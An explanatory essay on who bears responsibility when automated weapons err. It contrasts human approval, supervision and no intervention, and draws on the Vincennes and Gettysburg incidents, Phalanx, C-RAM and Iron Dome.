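# Who is responsible when a weapon errs: human approval, human supervision and no human intervention

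## The three configurations and the kinds of responsibility

Many armed forces operate weapons that can detect, track and attack targets with little human help. The most common ones defend bases and vehicles against attacks that arrive too fast for a person to respond. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that had these defensive weapons. Such weapons sometimes hit the wrong target. Who should be held responsible for the mistake depends partly on what the people around the weapon could have done about it, which engineers, soldiers and lawyers usually describe by saying that a person is in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop.

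The three arrangements differ most plainly in what happens when the human does nothing. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only if a person, the approver, approves that particular engagement, so it does not fire if the approver does nothing. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a supervisor watches, and it fires unless the supervisor stops it. The supervisor can step in only during the veto window, which runs from the moment he or she can first see an intended engagement to the last moment at which anyone can stop it. This window may last minutes or a fraction of a second. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene in the selection or engagement of targets once the weapon is active. The last human decision is made earlier, by the activator, who authorizes or switches on automatic engagement and sets its limits (an area, a period,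 a class of target). Supervised weapons also have an activator, since somebody must turn on the automatic mode before anyone can supervise it.

An approver's mistake is an action, while a supervisor's is usually a failure to act within a time limit largely set in advance by the target's speed and the weapon's design. Much of the dispute about supervised weapons is over whether this kind of veto leaves operators to take the blame for errors they had no realistic chance to prevent. Human inaction can be dangerous in both configurations. An approver who hesitates over a real missile leaves the base undefended, which is why armies automate the decision.

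### Where the vocabulary came from

"The loop" was at first an engineering term. In a control loop, a sensor measures some condition, a controller works out a correction and an actuator applies it, which changes what the sensor measures next. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what remains for a person to do when a computer runs such a loop. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, including human supervision of machines that did part of the work themselves. In a later workshop report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) defined supervisory control as an arrangement in which one or more operators set the starting conditions for a computer, monitor it and adjust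 it from time to time, while the computer closes the loop through its own sensors and effectors. They were considering power stations, modern aircraft and military command systems, and they admitted that researchers knew little about how errors arise between the operator and the computer.

Sheridan also ranked automation on a scale of ten levels, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applied to air defence for the US Army. At level 1 the operator does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of actions, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves, which amounts to a human in the loop. At level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts, which amounts to a human on the loop. From level 7 upward the computer acts first, and the operator learns of it afterwards,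 only on asking, or perhaps never. These levels correspond to a human out of the loop, but imperfectly, because the operator of a gun that fires repeated bursts at level 7 may still be able to prevent the second burst after being unable to prevent the first.

In 2009 the US Air Force predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of in it, monitoring the execution of certain decisions. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quoted that prediction as a warning and brought the three labels into the public debate on "killer robots". It called robotic weapons "human-in-the-loop" if they select targets and deliver force only on a human command, "human-on-the-loop" if they do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and "human-out-of-the-loop" if they do so without any human input or interaction.

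Human Rights Watch wrote the report to call for a preemptive ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, and it defined that category to suit this aim. The category includes every out-of-the-loop weapon, and also any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is too limited to be effective. Human Rights Watch set no minimum for the supervisor's veto, so it was unclear from the start how much of a veto a person needs to count as a supervisor.

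### Why the labels are ambiguous

The main difficulty is that whether a person is "in the loop" depends on which part of the weapon's operation the loop covers. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot uses the aircraft's radar to find a track (a moving object that the radar follows), determines that it is hostile, and releases the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates the best path to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if it covers the decision to launch, but not if it covers only the homing phase. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card written with Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, uses the same example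 and warns that where the loop lies has implications for responsibility.

Suppose, for example, that an AMRAAM destroys an airliner. The term "human in the loop" applies whether the pilot misjudged the track before launch or judged it correctly and the missile's radar then picked up a different aircraft. In the first case the pilot erred in approving the launch, but in the second the error arose in a phase that the pilot could not control.

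Scharre and Horowitz concluded that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A land mine and a toaster both have humans out of the loop once someone has set them, and both use very simple switches, but their tasks carry very different risks. A single attack involves many tasks, including finding a target, identifying it, choosing it over others, timing the shot and homing in. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, reduced these to four functions of a weapon: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided bomb may navigate and detonate by itself even though a person chose its target. By contrast, the Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun that South Korea tested along its border with the North, uses sensors to find people automatically, but a soldier decides whether to shoot.

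A weapon may have more than one mode, so a loop label describes its setting at a particular time. Human Rights Watch reported that the SGR-1 could not fire without a human command, but also that an engineering journal had described an automatic mode in which it could. Patriot, the American surface-to-air missile system, has both kinds of mode as well. An operator who switches a Patriot battery from semi-automatic to automatic to meet a ballistic missile is doing what Hawley and colleagues, borrowing from Sheridan, call trading control to the computer. An investigator of a mistaken engagement therefore has to establish which mode the weapon was in and who put it there.

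Authors also use the same words for different arrangements. For Human Rights Watch, a person who can only override the weapon is on the loop. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) gives the in-the-loop user complete control to start or stop the automation and the on-the-loop user control only over its planning, so a person with a stop button might count as in the loop under its definitions. Accounts of the same weapon can also conflict. The C-RAM is a rapid-firing gun that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. A US Army publication said that its operator certifies the target, as an approver would, whereas the defence writer Peter Singer said the operator really has only a veto.

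Manufacturers have their own reasons for choosing a label. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that circles over an area for hours until it detects an enemy radar, then destroys it. Its maker told Saxon (*Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, 2016) that there is always a man in the loop in target acquisition, but the company's promotional material described Harpy as detecting, engaging and destroying radars autonomously. On Saxon's reading, the last human decision is to launch the weapon, and that decision involves no judgment about any particular target.

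Some critics would abandon the loop metaphor altogether. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that it mixes two ideas. Keeping a friend "in the loop" means passing on information, normally without expecting any action, while a control loop exists to produce action. The difference matters for a supervisor, who may see an engagement but have no time to stop it, or may have a working stop button but no way to tell that the target is wrong. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, wants the Pentagon to stop evaluating artificial intelligence by this paradigm and look instead at how, and to what extent, humans keep control. War on the Rocks pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which categorizes them differently.

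These criticisms are right about loose usage, but the terms can be used more narrowly. If the decision (whether to engage this target) and the moment (the mode in force when the weapon fired) are specified, the effect of human inaction is definite. By that test, the AMRAAM pilot is in the loop for the engagement and out of it for the homing. The test cannot measure the quality of the human contribution. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to United Nations talks on such weapons as saying that an operator who approves strikes by reflexively pressing a button exercises "little, if any, judgment".

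### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" is as ambiguous as "loop". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several of its senses in 1968. Four of them matter for weapons, as does a fifth idea that people often confuse with them.

Role responsibility consists of the duties attached to a post, for which its holder must answer. A supervisor has a duty to watch the display and stop bad engagements, and that duty exists before anything goes wrong. Causal responsibility is how much a person's choices affected the outcome, and it can be close to zero even for someone with an important post.

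Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame, and philosophers commonly tie it to control. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. Her driving is one cause of the crash, but she is blameless if she drove carefully, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. Legal responsibility depends on whether a rule attaches a consequence to what happened, such as punishment, discipline or a duty to compensate. Criminal law mostly keeps the link to control and avoids punishing people for unlucky accidents. Other bodies of law can hold a state or a company responsible even when no individual is guilty.

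Finally, blame is the responsibility that courts, newspapers, commanders and the families of the dead actually assign, and they can be wrong. Researchers can use surveys to measure whom people blame, but not to establish who deserves it.

The five kinds of responsibility differ most when a supervisor has very little time to veto an engagement. If the supervisor has half a second and the display gives no hint of an error, role responsibility is still complete, because stopping bad engagements is the whole job. Causal responsibility is nearly nil, since almost anyone in that position would have let the weapon fire, and under the control principle moral responsibility falls with it. Legal responsibility depends on the rule in question. The supervisor may still be blamed heavily, particularly if those assigning blame consider only the job description.

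### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

There are two well-known ways in which the assignment of responsibility for an automated system can fail, and they pull in opposite directions.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 in discussing machines that learn. As Kneer and Christen reconstruct the argument, such a machine's behaviour changes over time and is hard to predict, so its designers, owners and users have only limited control over it and may be blameless for the harm it does, while blaming the machine makes little sense. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in 2007 with the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The argument depends on two premises: that the machine cannot be morally responsible,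 and that in some cases no human can be either. Most of the controversy is about the second premise, which is weaker for a defensive gun that follows preset rules than for the learning, reasoning machine in Sparrow's example.

"Gap" has also come to cover several different problems. Kneer and Christen summarize a literature survey by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who found four. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves the blame or the liability. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain what the system did. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency. An active responsibility gap arises earlier, when the people who design, control or use a system are not aware enough of their duties towards it, or are unable or unmotivated to meet them. A military could close one gap and leave another open, for instance by publishing a full technical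 account of an accident for which nobody was culpable.

The moral crumple zone is the opposite failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the term in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can protect the technology in a similar way, by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over while the system and its makers escape much of the damage. She based the idea on civilian accidents, chiefly the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Neither involved a weapon, so the concept is a reason to look for the same pattern among air defence crews, but not proof that it exists there.

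A responsibility gap, where too little responsibility can be assigned, can lead to a moral crumple zone, where one person carries too much of it. The philosopher John Danaher, whose argument Kneer and Christen set out and test, holds that people who see a serious harm want to punish somebody. If nobody deserves punishment, they still want to punish, and may settle on a person who took every reasonable precaution. Danaher calls this moral scapegoating. People may also blame the machine and so excuse a negligent human, sometimes with a manufacturer's encouragement.

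### A base-defence battery and a civilian aircraft

An imaginary case illustrates the three configurations and the kinds of responsibility. A battery of interceptor missiles protects an air base near a civilian flight route. The battery's software classifies radar tracks and proposes engagements. A small airliner carrying forty people strays off the route with a faulty transponder, the device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity. The software classifies the airliner as a cruise missile, and the battery shoots it down, killing everyone aboard.

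The aircraft, the software and the misclassification are the same in all three versions of the story. In the first, an approver sees the proposed engagement and presses the button. In the second, the battery is in automatic mode, and a supervisor has some seconds to veto the engagement but does not. In the third, an officer switched on automatic fire an hour earlier for a set sector and set ranges of speed and altitude, and after that nobody could stop an engagement.

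| | Approver | Supervisor | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last human decision before the shot | To approve this engagement | To let it go ahead, if there was time to decide anything | To switch on automatic fire |
| Result if the people on duty do nothing | No shot | The battery fires | The battery fires |
| Person closest to the error | Approver | Supervisor | Activator |

At least six parties might have to answer for the deaths. The operator approves the shot in the first version and supervises in the second, while in the third no operator has any power over the shot. The activator, who appears in the second and third versions, chose the limits within which the airliner was flying. In all three versions, the commander placed the battery near a civilian route, decided how to staff it and gave its crew their orders. A reviewing official may have approved the weapon years before. Providence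 notes that Pentagon policy provides for a panel of two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The manufacturer wrote the software that mistook an airliner for a missile, and designed the display on which a human might have noticed the mistake. The state owns the battery and employs almost all the other parties.

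Human Rights Watch considered whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself could be held responsible for the actions of a fully autonomous weapon, and found none of these options satisfactory. It thought that holding any of the first three liable would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that punishing the robot would be pointless. If it is right, this conclusion applies most directly to weapons that operate with no human intervention. Under human supervision, there is also a person at a console who can veto the weapon's actions, and who can therefore seem to be the one responsible.

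## When a human approves each engagement

Sensors, software and other people do most of the work of an engagement before the approver has to decide. This sequence is easiest to follow on warships fitted with Aegis, the US Navy's combined radar, computer and missile-control system, because Aegis records its measurements and the buttons its operators press. Two Aegis cruisers, USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024, fired on aircraft that posed no threat to them. Investigators treated the shot as the captain's decision in both cases.

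### From detection to firing

The first step is detection, and radar picks up an object long before anyone aboard the ship could see it. Lookouts on Vincennes could see for eight to ten miles, but the airliner that the ship later destroyed was 47 nautical miles away when radar first detected it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that the radar operators could not judge the object's size.

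The computer then joins successive radar returns into a track, gives it a number and works out its course, speed and altitude. The approver sees a symbol on a screen with some figures attached. Ships also share tracks over a data link, so a track can be renumbered and its old number given to another aircraft. The airliner began as track 4474 on Vincennes and soon became 4131, the number that another American ship, USS Sides, had given it. A British ship then used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than a hundred miles away, although Fogarty concluded that the link never mixed up the two aircraft.

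Classification labels the track. Software can do this by rule, using speed, height, origin and the reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, an electronic query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. On Vincennes, the first label came from a standing instruction to treat every track that began in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Aegis could not recognize types of aircraft, so people had to decide whether this one was a fighter. In a more automated weapon, the software also identifies the type of aircraft, and the approver may see only the result.

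The software, or an officer who advises the approver, then recommends firing, and the approver checks the recommendation. The approver can look for evidence outside the radar picture, such as an answer to a radio warning, an airline timetable, another ship's opinion or a report from a pilot who has flown close enough to look. Gathering this evidence takes time, and Vincennes could not get some of it. No American fighter pilot was near enough to identify the aircraft by eye. The ship had one radio for civilian frequencies, which the crew kept on the distress channel, and retuning it to reach an air traffic controller could take an hour.

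Approvers have first-hand knowledge only of consent and firing, because they perform those steps themselves. On Vincennes this took several people. Captain Will Rogers turned a firing key at 06:54:05 GMT. Three seconds later the officer coordinating air defence selected the missile, after pressing the wrong button several times. A third man pressed "firing authorize" at 06:54:19, and the first missile left the ship three seconds after that. He had already requested a guidance radar for the target more than twenty times, but the system rejected each request because the coordinator had not completed the authorization. These interlocks ensured that people had consented to the launch, but could not test whether they were right about the target.

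### Why the approver attracts the blame

The weapon would not have fired without the approver's consent. The approver had a duty to refuse consent for a wrong target, and we can identify who consented and when. Responsibility for earlier errors is harder to assign. Dozens of engineers may have worked on a confusing display over many years, none of them with a particular target in mind. A sailor who mistakes an airliner for a fighter makes a factual error that harms nobody until someone acts on it.

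These are good reasons to begin an investigation with the approver, but they do not show that the approver contributed most to the outcome. If an approver receives a false label with no sign of doubt and has no other source of information, almost any conscientious person in that position would consent. The consent is necessary for the shot, but the approver's causal responsibility is small (engineers have proposed ways to calculate it). That responsibility therefore depends largely on what else the approver could have found out, which both naval investigations examined at length.

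### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later two of the cruiser's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, believed he was shooting at an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack his ship.

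The key, the buttons and the ship's standing orders put Vincennes in the in-the-loop configuration for this engagement. The orders allowed only the captain and his tactical action officer to release weapons. The ship also had a rapid-firing gun in automatic mode, but with a "hold fire" setting on. Rogers ran air defence through "command by negation", a naval practice in which subordinates act on their own initiative unless the commander objects. He therefore approved the missile launch himself, but was closer to supervising the people who told him what the target was.

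Much of what they told him contradicted the data that Aegis was recording.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Mode II as well, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet at impact | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Position | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, just over 3 miles from its centre line | Veering off its route towards an attack position |

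The F-14 label probably came from a badly designed readout. One operator had a separate IFF device that picked up replies only from a fixed band of distances, which he had to move by hand. He selected the airliner's track but left the band over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, so the device still picked up signals from the airfield after the airliner had left. Atmospheric conditions carried radio signals unusually far, and Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground might have sent the reply. The operator announced a possible F-14. A colleague then attached "F-14" to the track on the large screens, where the operator's mistaken inference looked like information from the system.

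The false altitude is harder to explain. When the airliner was about 15 miles away, the sailor who coordinated tactical information began reporting that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he had become convinced the aircraft was an F-14 and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations, such as the sailor calling out distances that his listeners took for altitudes. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, which appeared only among the figures on small console displays. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had one of these displays directly in front of him and did not check it. He later said he had no reason to doubt the men making the reports.

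Some of the crew had doubts. One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. A sailor checked the timetable but overlooked the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the darkness in the control room, a difference in time zones and the airliner's late departure. The captain of Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft harmless, but his task was easier because it was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle.

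Fogarty found that Aegis had performed excellently and that no American had been negligent or culpable. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive and held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a battle.

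Crist had administratively censured one officer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the officer was at fault for passing information to Rogers without adequately verifying it. In a memorandum that the U.S. Department of Defense published with the investigation, Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci ordered Crist to withdraw the censure, so nobody was disciplined.

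Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported the gist of the findings while they were still leaking out. The headline is accurate about the radar, which measured the airliner correctly from take-off to impact. It is less fair to the men, because the officials who praised Aegis also wanted to change it. Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens and finding a way to make the IFF device follow the selected track. Crowe wanted more work on the displays so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest. They called the system excellent because of its measurements, but its design had left the captain dependent on what people shouted to him.

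The recordings also helped establish who had erred. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its corridor. The height and speed he gave matched the report Vincennes sent after the shooting. Without the recordings, investigators would have depended heavily on the memories of a crew that believed it had shot at a diving fighter.

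### USS Gettysburg and the two Super Hornets

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets were returning from strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement, which had responded with drones and cruise missiles. Gettysburg's crew mistook two returning F/A-18 Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both within about a minute. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

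The Navy's public summary does not give the ship's Aegis setting, so the mode has to be inferred from what investigators wrote about the people involved. They assessed the captain's "decision to shoot" and "decision to engage", which makes him an approver. Above him, the strike group's staff had something like a veto. Air Force Times reported that the battle watch captain, who could have cancelled the engagement or ordered a ceasefire, did neither for almost five minutes, even after someone had called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. Both missiles had ended their flight well before those five minutes were up.

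Soon after the incident, The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* noted that Gettysburg had much better sensors and networking than Vincennes. But several of these systems were working badly. Link 16, the network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The crew had restricted the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. The crew thought all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier, and their screens labeled the two jets "unknown".

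The ship was also poorly prepared to work with the carrier. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had not helped plan that night's strikes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days, and that the control room was changing watch as the jets returned.

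The Navy released its findings in December 2025. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented the incident. They thought sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. Investigators also found that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. The Vincennes crew, by contrast, had believed one another over accurate data.

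It is less clear who was held accountable for the mistake. The Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, of his post in January 2025. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved" but declined to publish the results, and the Navy blacked out the names and any punishments in the report. The regional naval commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the risk building up in the strike group.

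Officials said that the IFF fault was in software used across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies. They praised the contractors for fixing them quickly. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) does not mention the equipment. It attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and too little "forceful backup" (sailors challenging a decision they think is wrong) on the cruiser. The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failure had contributed, though the same article describes the IFF and radar malfunctions.

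### What the captain was supposed to know

Both captains approved firing on aircraft that their crews had misidentified, but the Navy cleared Rogers and faulted Hodges. Their circumstances partly explain the difference. Rogers was in a gun battle, and an unidentified aircraft that did not answer warnings was closing on him. Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision. Hodges was defending a carrier whose own jets were due back.

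The investigators also applied different tests. Crowe judged Rogers by "what was in his mind at the time" and saw no other prudent course. The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges by "the totality of information available" to him and held that he could have understood and reduced the weaknesses in his equipment and crew. Rogers would have looked much worse under that test, since a console beside him showed the correct altitude. Crowe's test would have helped Hodges, whose screens showed unknown aircraft and whose staff did not know that the IFF was broken.

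An approval requirement therefore establishes who consented, but not how much that person ought to have known. The stricter test encourages captains to learn about faulty equipment before they need it. It can also hold an approver responsible for information that was somewhere in the ship or the strike group but that nobody had brought to him. The more lenient test avoids this unfairness but risks excusing everyone. On Vincennes, for example, the captain had reasonably trusted his adviser, the adviser had trusted the sailors, and the sailors were under extreme stress.

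Because a person had approved the engagement, investigators in both cases could identify a real human fault. On Vincennes, a report was not verified at the decisive moment, and on Gettysburg, the decision to fire was made with a poor grasp of where friendly aircraft were. Equipment weaknesses contributed to both errors. The full investigations described those weaknesses in detail, but the short public versions emphasized crews and training and tended to leave the weaknesses out.

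### Does approval secure accountability?

One argument for requiring approval is that someone who knows they will be named as the person who made the decision has a reason to ask questions before a shot, and a crew that doubts a target knows whom to tell. Another is that after a mistake, investigators can identify the decision, who made it and what information that person had. They did so for Gettysburg even though much of the equipment had been failing. But approval does not guarantee accountability, since in the Vincennes case the Navy knew exactly who had consented and still held nobody to account.

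Critics reply that human approval adds little judgment if the approver can rely only on information from the machine. The robotics professor Mary Cummings, once a Navy fighter pilot, made a version of this argument in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She wrote that people under time pressure tend to overlook relevant evidence, and that asking them to absorb large amounts of information while making life-and-death decisions is "very far from meaningful human control". One of her examples is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The mistake came from faulty maps and a review that failed to catch it, long before any pilot released a bomb. In a planned strike of this kind, the pilot mostly confirms that the conditions for release are met, while the official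 who approved the target makes the meaningful decision.

Cummings would move responsibility to that earlier stage and require manufacturers and armed forces to certify that an autonomous weapon identifies targets better than people do. This approach suits fixed targets, which planners can study for days, better than an aircraft that appears seven minutes before a captain must decide. Cummings wanted to keep humans in control of attacks on moving targets for the time being because computer vision was too unreliable, and she acknowledged that engineers did not know how to test such systems for unforeseen conditions.

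The two naval cases only partly support the critics, because in both there was evidence available besides the machine's label. On Vincennes the crew could have read the correct altitude at a glance, and in the Red Sea other people in the strike group could have told Gettysburg that the jets were friendly. An approver's judgment is useful when he or she can get such evidence, either the measurements behind the label or a source that does not share the label's error, and has time to use it.

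Approvers can sometimes gain time by withholding consent. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance, he held off because his ship had detected no emissions from a fighter's radar, and he did not fire for more than another minute. He was preoccupied with the gunboats for much of that time, and the news he received about the aircraft was that it had begun to descend.

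## When a human supervises and can veto

An approver who is unsure of a target can delay firing by waiting, as Rogers did for more than a minute on Vincennes, but a supervised weapon fires unless the supervisor vetoes the attack in time. Armed forces accept this because some attacks leave no time for approval. Rapier, a British short-range missile system, took six seconds from detecting a target to launching at it, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

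### The Phalanx and C-RAM guns

Phalanx, a 20 mm rotary cannon with its own radars, is a warship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, its computer picks a target, opens fire and works out whether it has destroyed the target. General Dynamics' *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024) advertises Phalanx as the only deployed gun of its type that can carry out this whole sequence autonomously.

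The computer decides whether an object is a threat by checking whether it is getting closer, whether its present path would take it into the ship, and how fast it is moving. The crew can adjust the upper and lower speed limits, and the gun cannot engage anything outside them. None of these checks establishes what the object is, so a friendly jet flying straight at the ship within the speed limits could meet all three criteria. SIPRI notes that guns of this type seldom have an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile. Much of the protection against mistakes therefore has to be in place beforehand. A 2007 briefing by Raytheon, the American company that builds Phalanx, lists programmable sectors in which the gun will not engage.

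The supervisor sits at a control panel near the gun or in the ship's combat information centre. Newer versions of the gun have a thermal camera, so the supervisor can see the target itself as well as its radar track. The supervisor can stop an engagement by overriding the gun or using a "hold fire" setting like the one on Vincennes, but cannot stop shells already in the air. In manual mode, the computer only recommends firing and a person has to fire the gun, so the same weapon has a human in the loop.

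C-RAM puts this gun on land and connects it to radars that detect rockets and mortar shells soon after launch. The gun turns towards them and prepares to shoot at anything that comes within about 2,000 metres, according to StrategyPage's *Phalanx Mutates* (2007). The gun's shells explode at a set height if they miss, which reduces injuries on the ground.

C-RAM's operators may have a larger role than those of the ship's gun. Kenney's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (2012), a US Army article from the Oklahoma base where crews trained, credits them with certifying the target. Army Technology's *C-RAM system* adds that the gun crew has to communicate with a separate engagement operations cell, which an instructor considered one of the hardest things to teach. Neither source explains whether the gun would fire if the operator did nothing, so it remains unclear whether the operator is an approver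 or a supervisor.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, argues that the distinction between human approval and human supervision can disappear in practice. When a system runs at machine speed, Bode and Watts write, a requirement for approval becomes a "time-restricted veto". They are right that an approver with a few seconds may exercise no more judgment than a supervisor. But if the person freezes, only the supervised system can still fire.

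### Iron Dome and human approval

Iron Dome is an Israeli missile system that intercepts short-range rockets and artillery shells. Accounts of how soldiers use it describe a human approving launches, though people often assume that it always fires by itself. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016), for instance, wrote in *The Irony of the Iron Dome* that systems of this kind can identify, track and engage targets "without human interference". This may be correct about what the technology can do.

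Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* describes how Iron Dome's computer and operator handle a launch decision. The computer plots each rocket's path and predicts where it will land. The operator's map shows this prediction with the rocket's origin and current position, and marks the airspace in which crews must take extra care. Rockets that threaten a protected area turn red on the map, while the battery can save interceptors by ignoring those heading for open ground. Within a few seconds, the computer works through more than 800 possible interceptions for each target, taking account of no-fire zones and friendly aircraft. It then proposes the best one and requests permission to launch. The operator can approve the proposal, select a different plan or choose a particular launcher by hand.

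Israeli accounts of the crews agree with this. The Israeli military's *The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome* describes soldiers deciding in less than seven seconds whether to intercept a rocket. Ynet, an Israeli news site, describes crews who "green-light" interceptions with seconds to decide. Israel Today, which interviewed an operator, reported that soldiers always make the final decision.

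That "always" is hard to verify. SIPRI concluded that the mode of systems such as Iron Dome and Patriot depends on how close and how serious the threat is, and on the circumstances of the operation. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post says Iron Dome launches an interceptor "or recommends launch". Even if a soldier approves each launch, much of the other work is automatic. Israel Defense's *The Dome vs. the Qassam* says this is true of "the lion's share" of the interception process. All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* reports that even the choice between Iron Dome and Israel's longer-range defences is largely automated, under a policy set by the air force. These sources suggest that Iron Dome has a mode that requires approval and that crews have used it in combat. How often batteries run without approval, if they do, is not public.

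### Automatic modes on Aegis, and official silence

The captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg approved their ships' shots, but Aegis can also engage automatically. SIPRI reports that the full automatic mode is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. The Washington think tank CNAS explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that Aegis and Patriot have automatic modes to cope with raids too large for human operators. Crews can quickly return both systems to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the airspace they defend.

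Governments reveal little about which modes they use. SIPRI found too little information to compare the rules for different systems, so it could only assume that close-in guns normally operate with a human on the loop. In April 2014 the British MP Nia Griffith asked the Ministry of Defence what level of human control it required for Phalanx in automatic mode. The minister's reply, reproduced in UKPOL's *Nia Griffith* (2014), mentioned only "appropriate Command decision processes" and rules of engagement.

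The ministry was more specific that November, when it answered that a human has to authorize weapons release even with Phalanx (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*). This might mean that someone approves each burst, or that someone authorizes the automatic mode and the gun then fires by itself. The first reading suggests that the person at the panel is responsible for a mistaken engagement, and the second suggests that responsibility lies with whoever authorized the mode, perhaps hours earlier.

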